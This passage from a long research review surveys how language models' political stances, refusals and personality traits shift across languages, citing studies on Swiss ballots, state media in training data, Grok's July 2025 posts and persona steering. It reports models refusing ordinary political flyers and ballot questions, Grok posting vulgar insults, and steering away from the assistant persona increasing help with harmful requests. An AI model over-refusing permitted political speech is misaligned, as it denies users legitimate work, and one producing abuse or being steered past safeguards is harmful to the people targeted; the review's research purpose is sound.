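GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in every language on 47 of the 48 ballots, while Mistral Large did so on only half. Mistral's Romansh figures need some caution because it refused to answer 42 per cent of the questions in that language, and Barmettler left refusals out of both the yes rates and the comparison. If the refusals counted as no, Mistral's yes rate in Romansh would drop from 82 to about 48 per cent, still far above its rate in German. Llama's outlier was Italian, which has plenty of training text, so a shortage of text can't fully explain the differences between languages.

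GPT-5.4's 97.9 per cent is much stronger evidence of consistency than Grok's 83.3 per cent. Grok answered no to nearly everything, so its answers would mostly match in any language. If it had answered at random at the rates in the table, all four answers would still have matched on about 61 per cent of the ballots. For GPT-5.4, which said yes about half the time, the equivalent figure is only about 13 per cent.

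But GPT-5.4 may have answered consistently across languages because its training data included news reports of the results, rather than because it had a consistent view on the proposals. In German, its answers matched the actual outcome on 47 of the 48 ballots. Barmettler found no significant drop in how often models matched the outcome for votes held after their release, but that check involved few votes, with only eight each for Command A and Llama.

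German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently on welfare, military policy and relations with the EU. Barmettler found no correlation between how far the two groups split on a ballot and how far models' German and French answers diverged on it. We would expect a correlation if models took on the politics of the people who speak each language, but with 48 votes the study had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate one.

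### Why the results differ

Part of the conflict comes from what each study averaged. Weeber and colleagues' main result is an average over all their statements, and Amayuelas and colleagues also found that a language has almost no effect when averaged over topics. If a model favours one policy more in Spanish and another less, an overall average will hide both changes. The clearest differences in Weeber and colleagues' study appeared on single issues, but each of those results still combines between 16 and 55 statements, so opposite shifts can cancel out within an issue too.

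The choice of languages explains less than one might expect. Weeber and colleagues warn that their results may not extend beyond Western languages, but four of their five languages (English, German, French and Spanish) also appear in *Clash of Languages*. In its published averages, the variance between these four is about 90 per cent as large as that between all 16 languages. Without English, it falls to about half. English may stand out because models learn from so much English text, or because only the English prompts were not translations. Either way, Western languages differed considerably when the models wrote passages, so the form of the task must matter too.

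An agree-or-disagree question can't detect a change in opinion too small to reverse the answer. In an informal test from March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and smaller versions of both instead rated sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for "how important and positive they are for society". The test covered four languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, with 20 answers for each combination of model, language and topic.

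In Arabic, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored homosexuality relatively high. These two large models were almost perfectly consistent on the Swiss ballots, but the languages, subjects and scale were different there. If a score drops from 80 to 70, a model forced to choose between yes and no would probably still say yes. The scoring test used only one set of translated prompts and a small number of topics, so it can't establish that the models have a separate set of values for Arabic.

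*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) compares the formats more directly. The researchers asked models the same cultural questions in eight languages, once with answer options and once without. Answers agreed less across languages when the models had to write their own short phrase. Open answers can differ in more ways, including in wording that doesn't reflect different values. Even so, the result supports the idea that multiple-choice questions make a model look more consistent than it is in its ordinary writing.

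Consistency across languages does not simply rise or fall with model size. Two of the strongest models in the Swiss study were the most consistent, but Mistral Large, its developer's flagship, was the least. In the informal test, the two larger models varied more between languages than the smaller ones did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Weeber and colleagues found few differences between languages in models that are small and old by 2026 standards.

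Their screening may help explain why. Translating a question also rewords it, so a model that answers differently when a statement is rephrased in English is likely to answer differently in Italian too. Removing such models leaves the ones most likely to be consistent across languages. Screening makes sense for finding settled opinions, but people also use the models that fail it. The results from Amayuelas and colleagues, who did not screen their models, are closer to what those users get.

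### Consistent on hiring, divided on work

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, show that screening doesn't remove every difference. They used 24 questions from the European Values Study, an international survey with existing human translations in eight European languages. They asked each question in up to 5,760 versions, changing the language, the order of the answers and details such as whether letters or numbers marked the options. Of more than thirty models, they kept the seven that answered most consistently.

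In all seven models, the language predicted the answer better than the order of the options did, after adjusting for there being far more possible orders than languages. But how much the answers differed between languages depended on the question. In all eight languages, every model most often rejected the idea that men should have priority over women for jobs. On whether people need a job to develop their talents, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B most often agreed in three languages, was neutral in four and disagreed in one. Answers also differed between languages on the duty to have children and the duty to care for sick parents.

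Labat and colleagues suggest that training models to be harmless may have made their answers about discrimination more consistent across languages, while other questions received less attention. They didn't test this, but it would explain why a model can look consistent on the issues developers worry about most and still vary on ordinary questions about work and family.

Gender was among the most language-dependent topics in *Clash of Languages*, yet all the models in Labat and colleagues' study rejected job discrimination in every language. The form of the question may again explain the difference. A model can reject discrimination in every language and still write quite different "neutral" articles about gender policy, because an article also requires choices about what to emphasise. Language may matter even more where two countries are in conflict. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026)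 found that models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*.

### Missing answers

Refusals can distort a comparison in either direction. If a model refuses the questions it would have answered differently across languages, it will look more consistent than it is. If it refuses only in some languages, researchers may end up comparing different sets of questions.

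*Clash of Languages* recorded only 790 refusals among about 74,000 passages, most of them from three models. Excluding the affected combinations of model, language and topic raised the share of systematic variation due to language from 62 to 69.5 per cent, so refusals did not create the effect. Refusals mattered much more in the Swiss study, where Gemini refused 98 per cent of the short German questions but only 54 per cent of the Romansh ones. When it received the full German text, with arguments for and against, its refusal rate fell to 13 per cent.

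The language that produces the most refusals varies between tests. In the informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused all 20 times in Hindi. The magazine The Argument asked models World Values Survey questions in several languages and found more refusals in English and perhaps in French. Getting a refusal in one language and an opinion in another is an important difference for the user, so researchers should report refusals separately instead of only discarding them.

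### What the instruments measure

Most studies agree on which way models lean but disagree on how far. The Argument found that models mostly expressed liberal, secular values, even in languages whose speakers typically don't share them. When models did answer a question about people who dress or identify as the opposite sex, they usually agreed strongly that everyone should treat these people like anybody else. Only 12 per cent of human survey respondents strongly agreed.

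*Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by recording which arguments models mention, put first and develop at length. All eight models leaned left and libertarian on every measure, but the size of the lean varied, and the ranking of the models differed slightly between measures.

The Swiss study shows that even the direction of a model's political lean can depend on the test. Barmettler also gave the models the German questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. They agreed most with left and centre-left parties on the questionnaire, but on the actual ballots most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour on the ballots. Barmettler suggests that models may endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific bills. If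 so, a difference between languages on a questionnaire may not predict a difference in answers about actual legislation.

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, are more sceptical about what shifts between languages mean. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight open models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and option order. Changing the language often moved the results by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10, far less than the average distance of 3.15 points reported by Helwe and colleagues. The two studies calculated their figures differently, and Debevc and colleagues also designed their test so that answers that ignored the statement would cancel out.

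They interpret the remaining shifts as measurement drift, not as evidence that a model reasons differently in each culture, mainly because models with an assigned political identity kept roughly the same relative positions in every language. This is good evidence that models understand "left" and "right" similarly across languages, but weaker evidence about the default stance. An assigned identity determines much of what a model answers and, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues found, can change the pattern of shifts between languages.

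Debevc and colleagues also show that a model can appear moderate and consistent without having an opinion. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, landed near the centre, and its individual answers pointed left or right no more consistently than chance. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, 71 per cent of answers on economic statements pointed left. The small model would give similar average results in any language because it barely responds to the statements. Agreement between languages is therefore meaningful only once researchers have shown that a model's answers depend on what it is asked.

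The measurement method also affects how much the choice of model seems to matter. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgments in these descriptions differed between languages, and also between models from different parts of the world. *Clash of Languages* found that the model mattered little, but it measured each model against that model's own arguments. On that scale, two models could have similar neutral points even if they lean in opposite directions in everything they write.

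To isolate the effect of a trait such as irreverence or contrarianism, researchers therefore have to measure the default stance with the same questions, language and format they use to test the trait. A published figure for "Spanish" or "Hindi" can't substitute for this. The default answers must also leave room for the trait to change the score. In German, Grok answered no on 45 of the 48 Swiss ballots without being told to be contrarian. It did so almost as often on progressive proposals as on conservative ones, so an instruction to oppose things could hardly have changed its score.

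## Where the local reference point comes from

To be contrarian about Polish politics, a model needs some idea of what most Poles accept. It could get that idea from three kinds of text. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of documents, mostly from the web. In later training, developers use example conversations and ratings of answers to turn it into an assistant. While it is answering, the model may also read web pages, search results or other people's posts.

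Any of these could give a model a different consensus, set of targets and list of taboos in each language. Newspapers repeat what a country's institutions treat as settled, and party supporters repeat the same charges against the same politicians. Taboos are harder to learn because people tend not to write down what they can't say. A model has to pick them up indirectly, such as from reports of prosecutions or insults aimed at people who break them.

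### State media in the pretraining text

The best evidence on pretraining concerns China. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues used six studies to trace a path from state-controlled media to chatbots' answers. They first searched the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text, for five-word sequences from news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. About 3.1 million documents (1.64 per cent) matched, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent. State media therefore made up a good deal of the text from which a model would learn about Chinese politics, though little of the Chinese text overall.

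Companies such as OpenAI don't disclose their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs that commercial models had memorised the same material. They gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models produced the correct second half 3 to 10 per cent of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from general web text. The phrases were clearly in the models' training data, though some may have come from other websites that quoted them.

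To test the effect of such text, the researchers continued pretraining Llama-2-13b, an older open model from Meta, on state media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons in Chinese. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the retrained one called China a democracy. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* warns that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the effect the same documents have when mixed into ordinary pretraining.

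Commercial models showed the difference we would expect from the experiment. In a blind test, nine people compared the models' Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The difference also appeared with real users' questions, and it was greater in larger models. Waight and colleagues found similar differences for Russia and North Korea.

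The last of the six studies covered 37 countries that each have a dominant language of their own. The less free a country's media, the more favourable the answers about its government were in its own language compared with English. Where the press was free, answers in the local language differed little from those in English or were slightly less favourable. The researchers have since repeated the comparison with GPT-5.5 in 38 countries and found the same pattern.

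This cross-national result is a correlation, and the countries differ in more than press freedom. Turkmen, for example, has far less text on the web than Norwegian, and a model that writes a language poorly might give blander and more polite answers in it. The China studies make the state media explanation more convincing, but nobody outside the companies can remove state media from a commercial model's training data and see whether the difference disappears. Shared pretraining text would at least explain why competing models shift between languages in similar ways.

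The GPT-5.5 comparison is also limited to countries that are home to at least 70 per cent of their language's speakers, which excludes English, Spanish and Arabic. Pretraining text in those languages mixes many national debates, so it can't by itself supply a single consensus.

### Two languages, two sides

In a dispute between two countries, each language is likely to have its own consensus about who is right. Alali and colleagues, whose study appeared in January 2026, asked nine models about seven such disputes in the languages of both sides. They used three wordings in each language and took the majority answer as the model's stance. Two models couldn't handle the translated questions. Among the other seven, the stance reversed between the two languages in 18 of 49 combinations of model and dispute, or 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, sided with Greece over the Aegean islands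 in Greek and with Turkey in Turkish.

Some of these reversals would have happened without a change of language, because models also change their answers when a question is reworded. As a rough comparison from the study's other results, reversing the framing of the question in English changed the stance of the same seven models in 15 of 168 cases (9 per cent), while translating the question changed it in 30 of 126 (24 per cent). Translation had more chances to produce a change, since the disputes had two translations and a change in either one counted. But that would raise a 9 per cent rate only to about 12, so language probably had an effect beyond that of rewording.

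Alali and colleagues suggest that Turkish documents more often support Turkey's position, and that a Turkish question leads the model to rely on them more. This is plausible, but they didn't examine any training text. In most cases the model also took the same side in both languages. Every model answered that Palestinians are oppressed, whatever the language or wording. Grok-3-mini's stance changed with the language on one of 18 issues, the fewest of any model, while DeepSeek's changed on seven.

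### Later training on conversations

Some evidence suggests that national preferences come mainly from later training. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven open models before and after this training. They described incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and order so that neither would affect the result. They scored preferences in log-odds, where 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

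After pretraining, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15 on China, close to neutral, although most of its pretraining text was Chinese. After further training, it scored +2.91. All three Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted in its favor. Six of the seven models therefore shifted towards their developer's country or region, but with so few models, this could still be chance.

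The result conflicts with the *Nature* study less than it appears to. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and hasn't been trained to give opinions, so a neutral score may mean that the question didn't bring out a preference, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge. They also used generic incidents and left out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where Chinese state media differ most from the foreign press. Pretraining may supply the arguments, and later training may make the model more likely to take a side, though neither study tested this.

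The language of the prompt could bring out a preference or weaken it. Mistral's French-made model scored −1.46 on France when prompted in English and +0.45 when prompted in French. Chinese prompts made five of the seven finished models more favourable to China but made Qwen less favourable. On average, the shift was not significantly larger in the finished models than it had been before their later training.

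It is less clear that this stage teaches a model what is controversial in each country. Weeber and colleagues showed that opinions learned from English examples carry over into other Western languages. They also cite an earlier suggestion that the people who write training examples tend to be young, well educated and liberal. If so, later training could give a model the same consensus for every country. A contrarian model would then argue against its trainers' views in both Warsaw and Delhi, where those views may already be unpopular.

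### What a model reads while answering

Text in the prompt can change a model's position without any training. When Alali and colleagues put one short opposing argument before the question, the seven models that could also handle translations changed their stance in 27 of 168 cases (16 per cent). For example, GPT-5 first answered that a desire for democracy had driven the Arab Spring, but when the prompt included a brief counterargument, it answered that democracy had not been the main motive.

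Grok-3-mini gave way on only one of the 24 issues. The researchers used it through xAI's API, so it had no thread to read and presumably no instruction to reflect a post's context. The result fits xAI's claim that instructions made Grok too compliant in July 2025. But Grok-3-mini was a smaller model than the one on X, and a single polite argument is much weaker pressure than a thread of angry posts.

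The language of the material may matter separately from the language of the request. Bladon and Bent tested this by translating only the description of an incident or only the question about it. These are the scores for China:

| Incident | Question | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | −3.02 | +3.09 |
| English | Chinese | −1.09 | +2.40 |
| Chinese | English | −0.03 | +2.52 |
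| Chinese | Chinese | −0.07 | +1.86 |

They conclude that the language of the incident drives the effect. Their figures support that only for Mistral, and even there translating the question alone produced about two-thirds of the change. In Qwen, the language of the question mattered slightly more than that of the incident. The Mistral scores are also unreliable, because in English the model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 9 per cent.

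If the Mistral result holds up, someone asking Grok a question in English under a Polish thread could get an answer with a Polish reference point. But neither experiment let a model search for its own material. A search engine or social network also selects what the model sees, by language, popularity and recency. On X, a model could therefore treat the most prominent posts as the national consensus, though this is an inference.

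### Whom models praise and whom they criticise

To see whether the targets themselves change with the language, researchers have to ask models about particular people. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, by Maarten Buyl and others, did this on the largest scale, with 19 models and 3,991 political figures. The researchers first asked a model, without mentioning politics or bias, to describe a person in one of the six UN languages. In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated how favourably its writer seemed to view the person. The researchers had labelled each figure with political positions, so they could see which kinds of people were rated favourably in each language.

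Answers in Russian were relatively favourable to figures who sympathised with Russia or the Soviet Union, and answers in Chinese were harsh on critics of China. English, French and Spanish answers resembled one another and favoured people known for supporting human rights, equality and minorities. Differences by developer's region were broadly similar. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* compared American models in English with Chinese models in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because both the language and the developer differ in that comparison, it can't show how much of the effect comes from each.

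*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu et al., 2026) kept the language the same and changed the country. Its benchmark, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts by politicians from the ruling and opposition camps of 23 countries, with the non-English posts translated into English. Given a post, each of nine models answered five multiple-choice prompts about its own position and wrote a reply and a comment, which a second model classified. A stance counted only if it was reasonably consistent across these formats.

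Models did not always side with the opposition in the five places with published results, so their reference point is not simply whoever holds power. In Russia, most models opposed the ruling party's posts more often than they supported them, and supported the opposition's posts more often than they opposed them. GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4 per cent of the ruling party's posts and 42 per cent of the opposition's. But models supported both camps in Ukraine and both Palestinian camps. In the United States, most models favoured the Democrats, whom the benchmark classes as the opposition. Some of the American posts date from 2023 and 2024, when the Democrats held the presidency, so party explains this preference better than who was in power.

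The benchmark includes India, Turkey, France and Britain, where Grok caused disputes, but Osman and colleagues report no results for those countries and did not test Grok. The stances also depended heavily on the format. Multiple-choice prompts produced a clear stance from one Google model in 73 per cent of cases, but its reply and comment both matched that stance in only about half of those cases.

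### Taboos that models respect

Refusals can reveal a taboo that a model has learned. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions. The requests, all in English and sent from Australia, covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the first group and 14 per cent about the second.

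The table shows how many protest flyers three of the models produced out of five requests for each leader:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Charles III | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
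| Xi Jinping | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The language and the user's location were the same throughout, so changing the name of the country or leader was enough to change the answer. Gemini's answers sometimes cited the Thai law against insulting the king. Explanations like this don't reliably show why a model refused. For example, one of Claude's answers claimed that its refusal to target Erdoğan applied to "any political figure, regardless of country". But explanations like Gemini's do show that the model connects a particular taboo with a particular country.

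The models' refusals did not closely match local law. Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer about Erdoğan, although Turkish law protects him, while Claude mostly refused to write about Taiwan's president, who has no such enforced protection. The models may have learned which subjects people treat as sensitive, and Taiwan is often one of them. The Oversight Board tested only outputs, so it couldn't tell whether the pattern came from pretraining, later training or deliberate restrictions.

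When models gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that tolerate criticism, but also more likely to answer that there was no good reason to protest against those that don't. In the restrictive countries, the answers against protesting were often warnings to the user about danger. 57 per cent of them mentioned risk, compared with 12 per cent elsewhere. A simple count of "pro-government" answers would miss this.

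Grok's criticism of Modi in India could have come from a left-wing default or from irreverence towards anyone in power, and the opinion questions also help to distinguish the two. Grok 4 Fast gave a favourable opinion in only 3 per cent of its answers about the United States under Trump and 2 per cent of those about Chile, where the named president, Boric, was a left-winger. That suggests it is harsh towards governments of either side. But GPT-5 mini was just as hard on Chile, so the harshness isn't peculiar to Grok. Nor was Grok equally harsh about every country, since 49 per cent of its answers about Taiwan were favourable.

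### From different text to a different target

These studies show that the default stance varies with the language, the country and the developer, but they did not test a personality trait. For a trait to re-anchor to local politics, a model must identify a view as the local consensus, whether or not it would express that view itself, and direct the trait against it. The refusals are evidence that models can identify a local taboo. A model that can identify insults to the Thai king as taboo could use that ability to produce them when told to be "politically incorrect", but the same instruction might equally lead it to American controversies.

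Suppose a model's answers about the Chinese government score 60 out of 100 for favourability in Chinese and 40 in English, and a developer tells it to be contrarian. If the model judges what the consensus is from each language's text, it will oppose the official line in Chinese and the critical foreign press in English. Both scores might move to 50. Anyone who compared only the final scores would call the model consistent, although the same instruction had moved its answers in opposite directions. If the model instead treats "contrarian" as a fixed set of opinions hostile to Beijing, both scores should fall.

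Bladon and Bent came closest to testing a general instruction when they told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". On the question of which side acted more justifiably, its preference for China fell from 3.09 to 1.37, so the instruction weakened the default stance but didn't remove it. Neutrality may be a special case, however, because a neutral model has to avoid taking any side, while a contrarian one has to pick a side to oppose.

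Grok's Turkish posts are hard to explain by training text alone. If Turkey follows the pattern in the *Nature* study, answers in Turkish should be more favorable to its government than answers in English, yet Grok posted vulgar insults about Erdoğan. Grok's instructions or its users' requests must have outweighed any pro-government lean from the training text. The Polish posts don't conflict with the pattern in this way, because Poland's press is much freer and the pattern predicts little difference between answers in Polish and English.

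## Whether a trait has the same strength in every language

A trait's strength, as well as its target, may vary by language. In July 2025, Grok's posts were extremely rude in Polish and Turkish as well as in English, so a trait can be strong outside English. But we can't tell from the posts that made the news how rude Grok was on average.

### Claude's manner in 20 languages

The largest study of ordinary use is Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which someone had given Claude a subjective task, such as advising on a new job. The sample included about 5,000 conversations for each of three Claude models in each of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

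The researchers took 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's answers and merged similar ones by hand into 339. Claude then labelled each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Because so many labels would be hard to compare across languages, the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. Answers labelled "warm" were often also labelled "encouraging" and "positive", and less often "rigorous" or "accurate". A single scale from warmth to rigour can therefore summarise many labels, and a conversation's position on it depends on which group of values is more prominent.

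The procedure produced four such axes:

| Axis | What the two ends mean | Where Claude leaned furthest each way |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Accommodating the user, or guarding against harm | Arabic; English |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, or accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining fully, or doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
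| Candour or execution | Admitting uncertainty, or giving a polished, confident answer | Dutch; Indonesian |

The comparison controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Without these controls, Claude might look warmer in Hindi only because more Hindi speakers asked for comfort or wrote warmly themselves. The comparison did not control for who the users were. Anthropic says a user's age, profession and region could influence Claude through subtle differences in tone, and these characteristics probably differ between people who write in Dutch and those who write in Indonesian.

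Claude's warmth and candour varied most between languages. In Hindi and Arabic it was more polite, used more humour and more often affirmed a person's ideas. In English and Russian it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, may therefore get different impressions of its quality.

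Sceptics also challenge assumptions and ask for evidence, so Claude would already be more sceptical in Russian than in Hindi before being instructed to be sceptical. A difference in warmth could also look like a difference in politics. Suppose critics of the government ask most of the political questions in both languages. If Claude affirms their claims in Hindi but asks for evidence in Russian, its Hindi answers will look more hostile to the government, even though it has applied no political standard in either language.

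The four axes capture only 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values, and none of them is political, so two languages could match on all four and still differ in many other ways. The shifts between languages may also be too small to notice in a single conversation. The largest gap between models was 0.38 standard deviations, between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the deference axis. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be more deferential than a random Opus 4.7 conversation about 61 per cent of the time. A language gap of that size would matter mainly when comparing thousands of conversations.

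Claude's labels may also be unreliable. Hindi speakers mark respect through pronouns and verb endings, so Claude may have mistaken ordinary grammar for politeness, and politeness for warmth.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences between languages. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more data. The kind of data may matter too, since some languages might have a larger share of professional writing. Anthropic also isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or it may match its intended character more closely in some languages than in others. Claude's constitution, which describes that character, doesn't specify how its values should vary by language. How much variation is desirable may depend on the trait. Many Hindi speakers might welcome a politer Claude, but few people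 in any language would want it to correct fewer of their mistakes.

### Personality questionnaires

Questionnaires are an easier way to measure traits. In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers in China gave five chatbots the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-item test of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat each took the test 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it 30 times in French, according to *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a report on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus. For openness, which covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, GPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, on a scale that starts at 1.

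Repeating the test can't remove an error in the translation. The English score is also close to the maximum, so an instruction to be more open could raise it by at most 0.26 points, while the Chinese score could rise by almost a full point. A developer who compared the two increases might wrongly conclude that the instruction works better in Chinese.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Language Switching on Personality Traits in LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of language from that of translation. They gave GPT-4o another test, the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire-Revised, and found weak but statistically significant differences between languages. They attribute some of these to the change of language itself rather than to translation. GPT-4o's scores also differed between five English-speaking countries, in line with cultural stereotypes, according to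 UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used*. A trait's apparent strength can therefore depend on the country as well as the language.

Language may affect how a model expresses a trait more than how strong the trait is. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which models gave more relationship-focused answers in Chinese and more individualistic and analytical ones in English. A model with that tendency might contradict a user less bluntly in Chinese even if it disagreed just as often.

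Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, and it isn't clear what they measure in a model. A person who agrees that they are sometimes shy is recalling particular occasions, but a model has none to recall and may only be describing a typical helpful assistant. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that seven models, including GPT-4o, scored higher than 70 human participants on self-reported conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, which are roughly the traits a company would advertise in an assistant.

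Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Aren't Human*, examine whether models' test answers meet six defining characteristics of personality, a question they say earlier Big Five research neglected. Their later *Personality Without Persons?* (2026) extends the criticism with tests of 244 models. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) object that previous studies rarely checked models' self-reports against their behaviour. This matters when comparing languages because a model could describe itself identically in English and Hindi but behave differently in each.

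### Brevity carried over better than questioning

*Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) studied behaviour directly. The researchers trained a model to adopt a Socratic persona, which gives short answers and responds with questions. They then tested it in Slovak, English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, using prompts meant to strain the persona.

The short answers carried over well between languages, but the questioning was much less reliable. The researchers attribute this to how the model splits words into fragments and to the lack of training that compares better and worse answers in each language. Another possible reason is that questioning a user well takes a better command of the language than being brief. The model can be brief by stopping early, but to question well it has to find the weak point in what the user wrote.

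Scepticism and contrarianism are more like questioning than like brevity. If they weaken in other languages as questioning does, a developer who tested only whether a "short and sceptical" persona stayed short would overestimate how well the whole instruction worked in those languages.

### A trait as a direction

Conversations and questionnaires show only a model's output. Researchers can also look at its activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The direction for cheerfulness runs from the average point for many gloomy answers to the average point for many cheerful ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations, which is called steering, should make its answers more cheerful.

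Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated way to find such directions from the name of a trait, such as "evil", and a description of it. Developers can use these directions to check whether a model's personality is changing during a conversation or training.

To compare the directions for a trait in two languages, researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

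Here a and b are the two directions, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so even a similarity of 0.4 means the directions are related.

### The assistant persona in 31 languages

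In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) made this comparison in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Their November study examined the default assistant persona rather than a single trait like scepticism. The default persona is the character a model shows when nobody has given it another one.

The researchers told Qwen to play 30 roles, including a doctor, a hacker, an alien and a provocateur, and asked it 50 questions in each role. Another model judged which answers were fully in character. The researchers averaged the activations for those answers and subtracted the result from the average for answers given without a role. The difference is a direction that points from role-playing towards the default assistant. They did this in English and 30 other languages, using machine-translated prompts.

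Similarity to the English direction ranged from 0.378 in Swahili to 0.911 in Spanish, with an average of 0.743. It was closely related to how much text each language has on the web, which the researchers estimated from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages:

| Language's share of web pages | Examples | Average similarity to English | Answers fully in character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Spanish, French, Russian | 0.846 | 82.4% |
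| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | Tamil, Urdu, Swahili | 0.577 | 37.9% |

Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate runs in English had a similarity of 0.969, and two in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886. Correcting for the noise in both languages would raise Swahili's similarity to English only from 0.378 to about 0.41. Squaring the similarity gives a rough measure of how much two directions overlap, which is about 83 per cent for Spanish and English and 14 per cent for Swahili and English.

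Yoo and colleagues also considered whether the languages with little text share less vocabulary with English, or whether Qwen splits their words into more fragments. Neither fully explained the relationship with the amount of web text. The pattern also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. A different way of extracting the persona gave higher similarities, from 0.918 for the languages with the most text to 0.713 for those with the least, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than any single number.

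The last column of the table is the study's closest measure of trait strength. The same kind of role instruction put Qwen fully in character more than twice as often in the languages with the most text as in those with the least. The judging model may have missed some of the characters Qwen played in Tamil or Urdu, but Qwen's activations showed a similar pattern. The default assistant and the other characters were closer together in languages with less text, so it was less clear whether Qwen was acting as the assistant or as someone else, with or without a role.

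A contrarian instruction might therefore have a weaker effect in Tamil than in French, with Hindi in between. The 31 languages did not include Polish or Turkish, and Grok is a different model, so the results can't explain how strongly Grok's personality showed in July 2025.

The English direction was still useful in other languages. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine of them, using either the English direction or the language's own, and measured how often it helped with harmful requests. Strong steering towards the assistant persona made Qwen help less often, by a similar amount with either direction. Steering away from the assistant made it help more often, and the increase was on average about two percentage points larger with the language's own direction. So directions that differ greatly in angle can still have similar effects on behaviour.

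### Why Chinese is the exception

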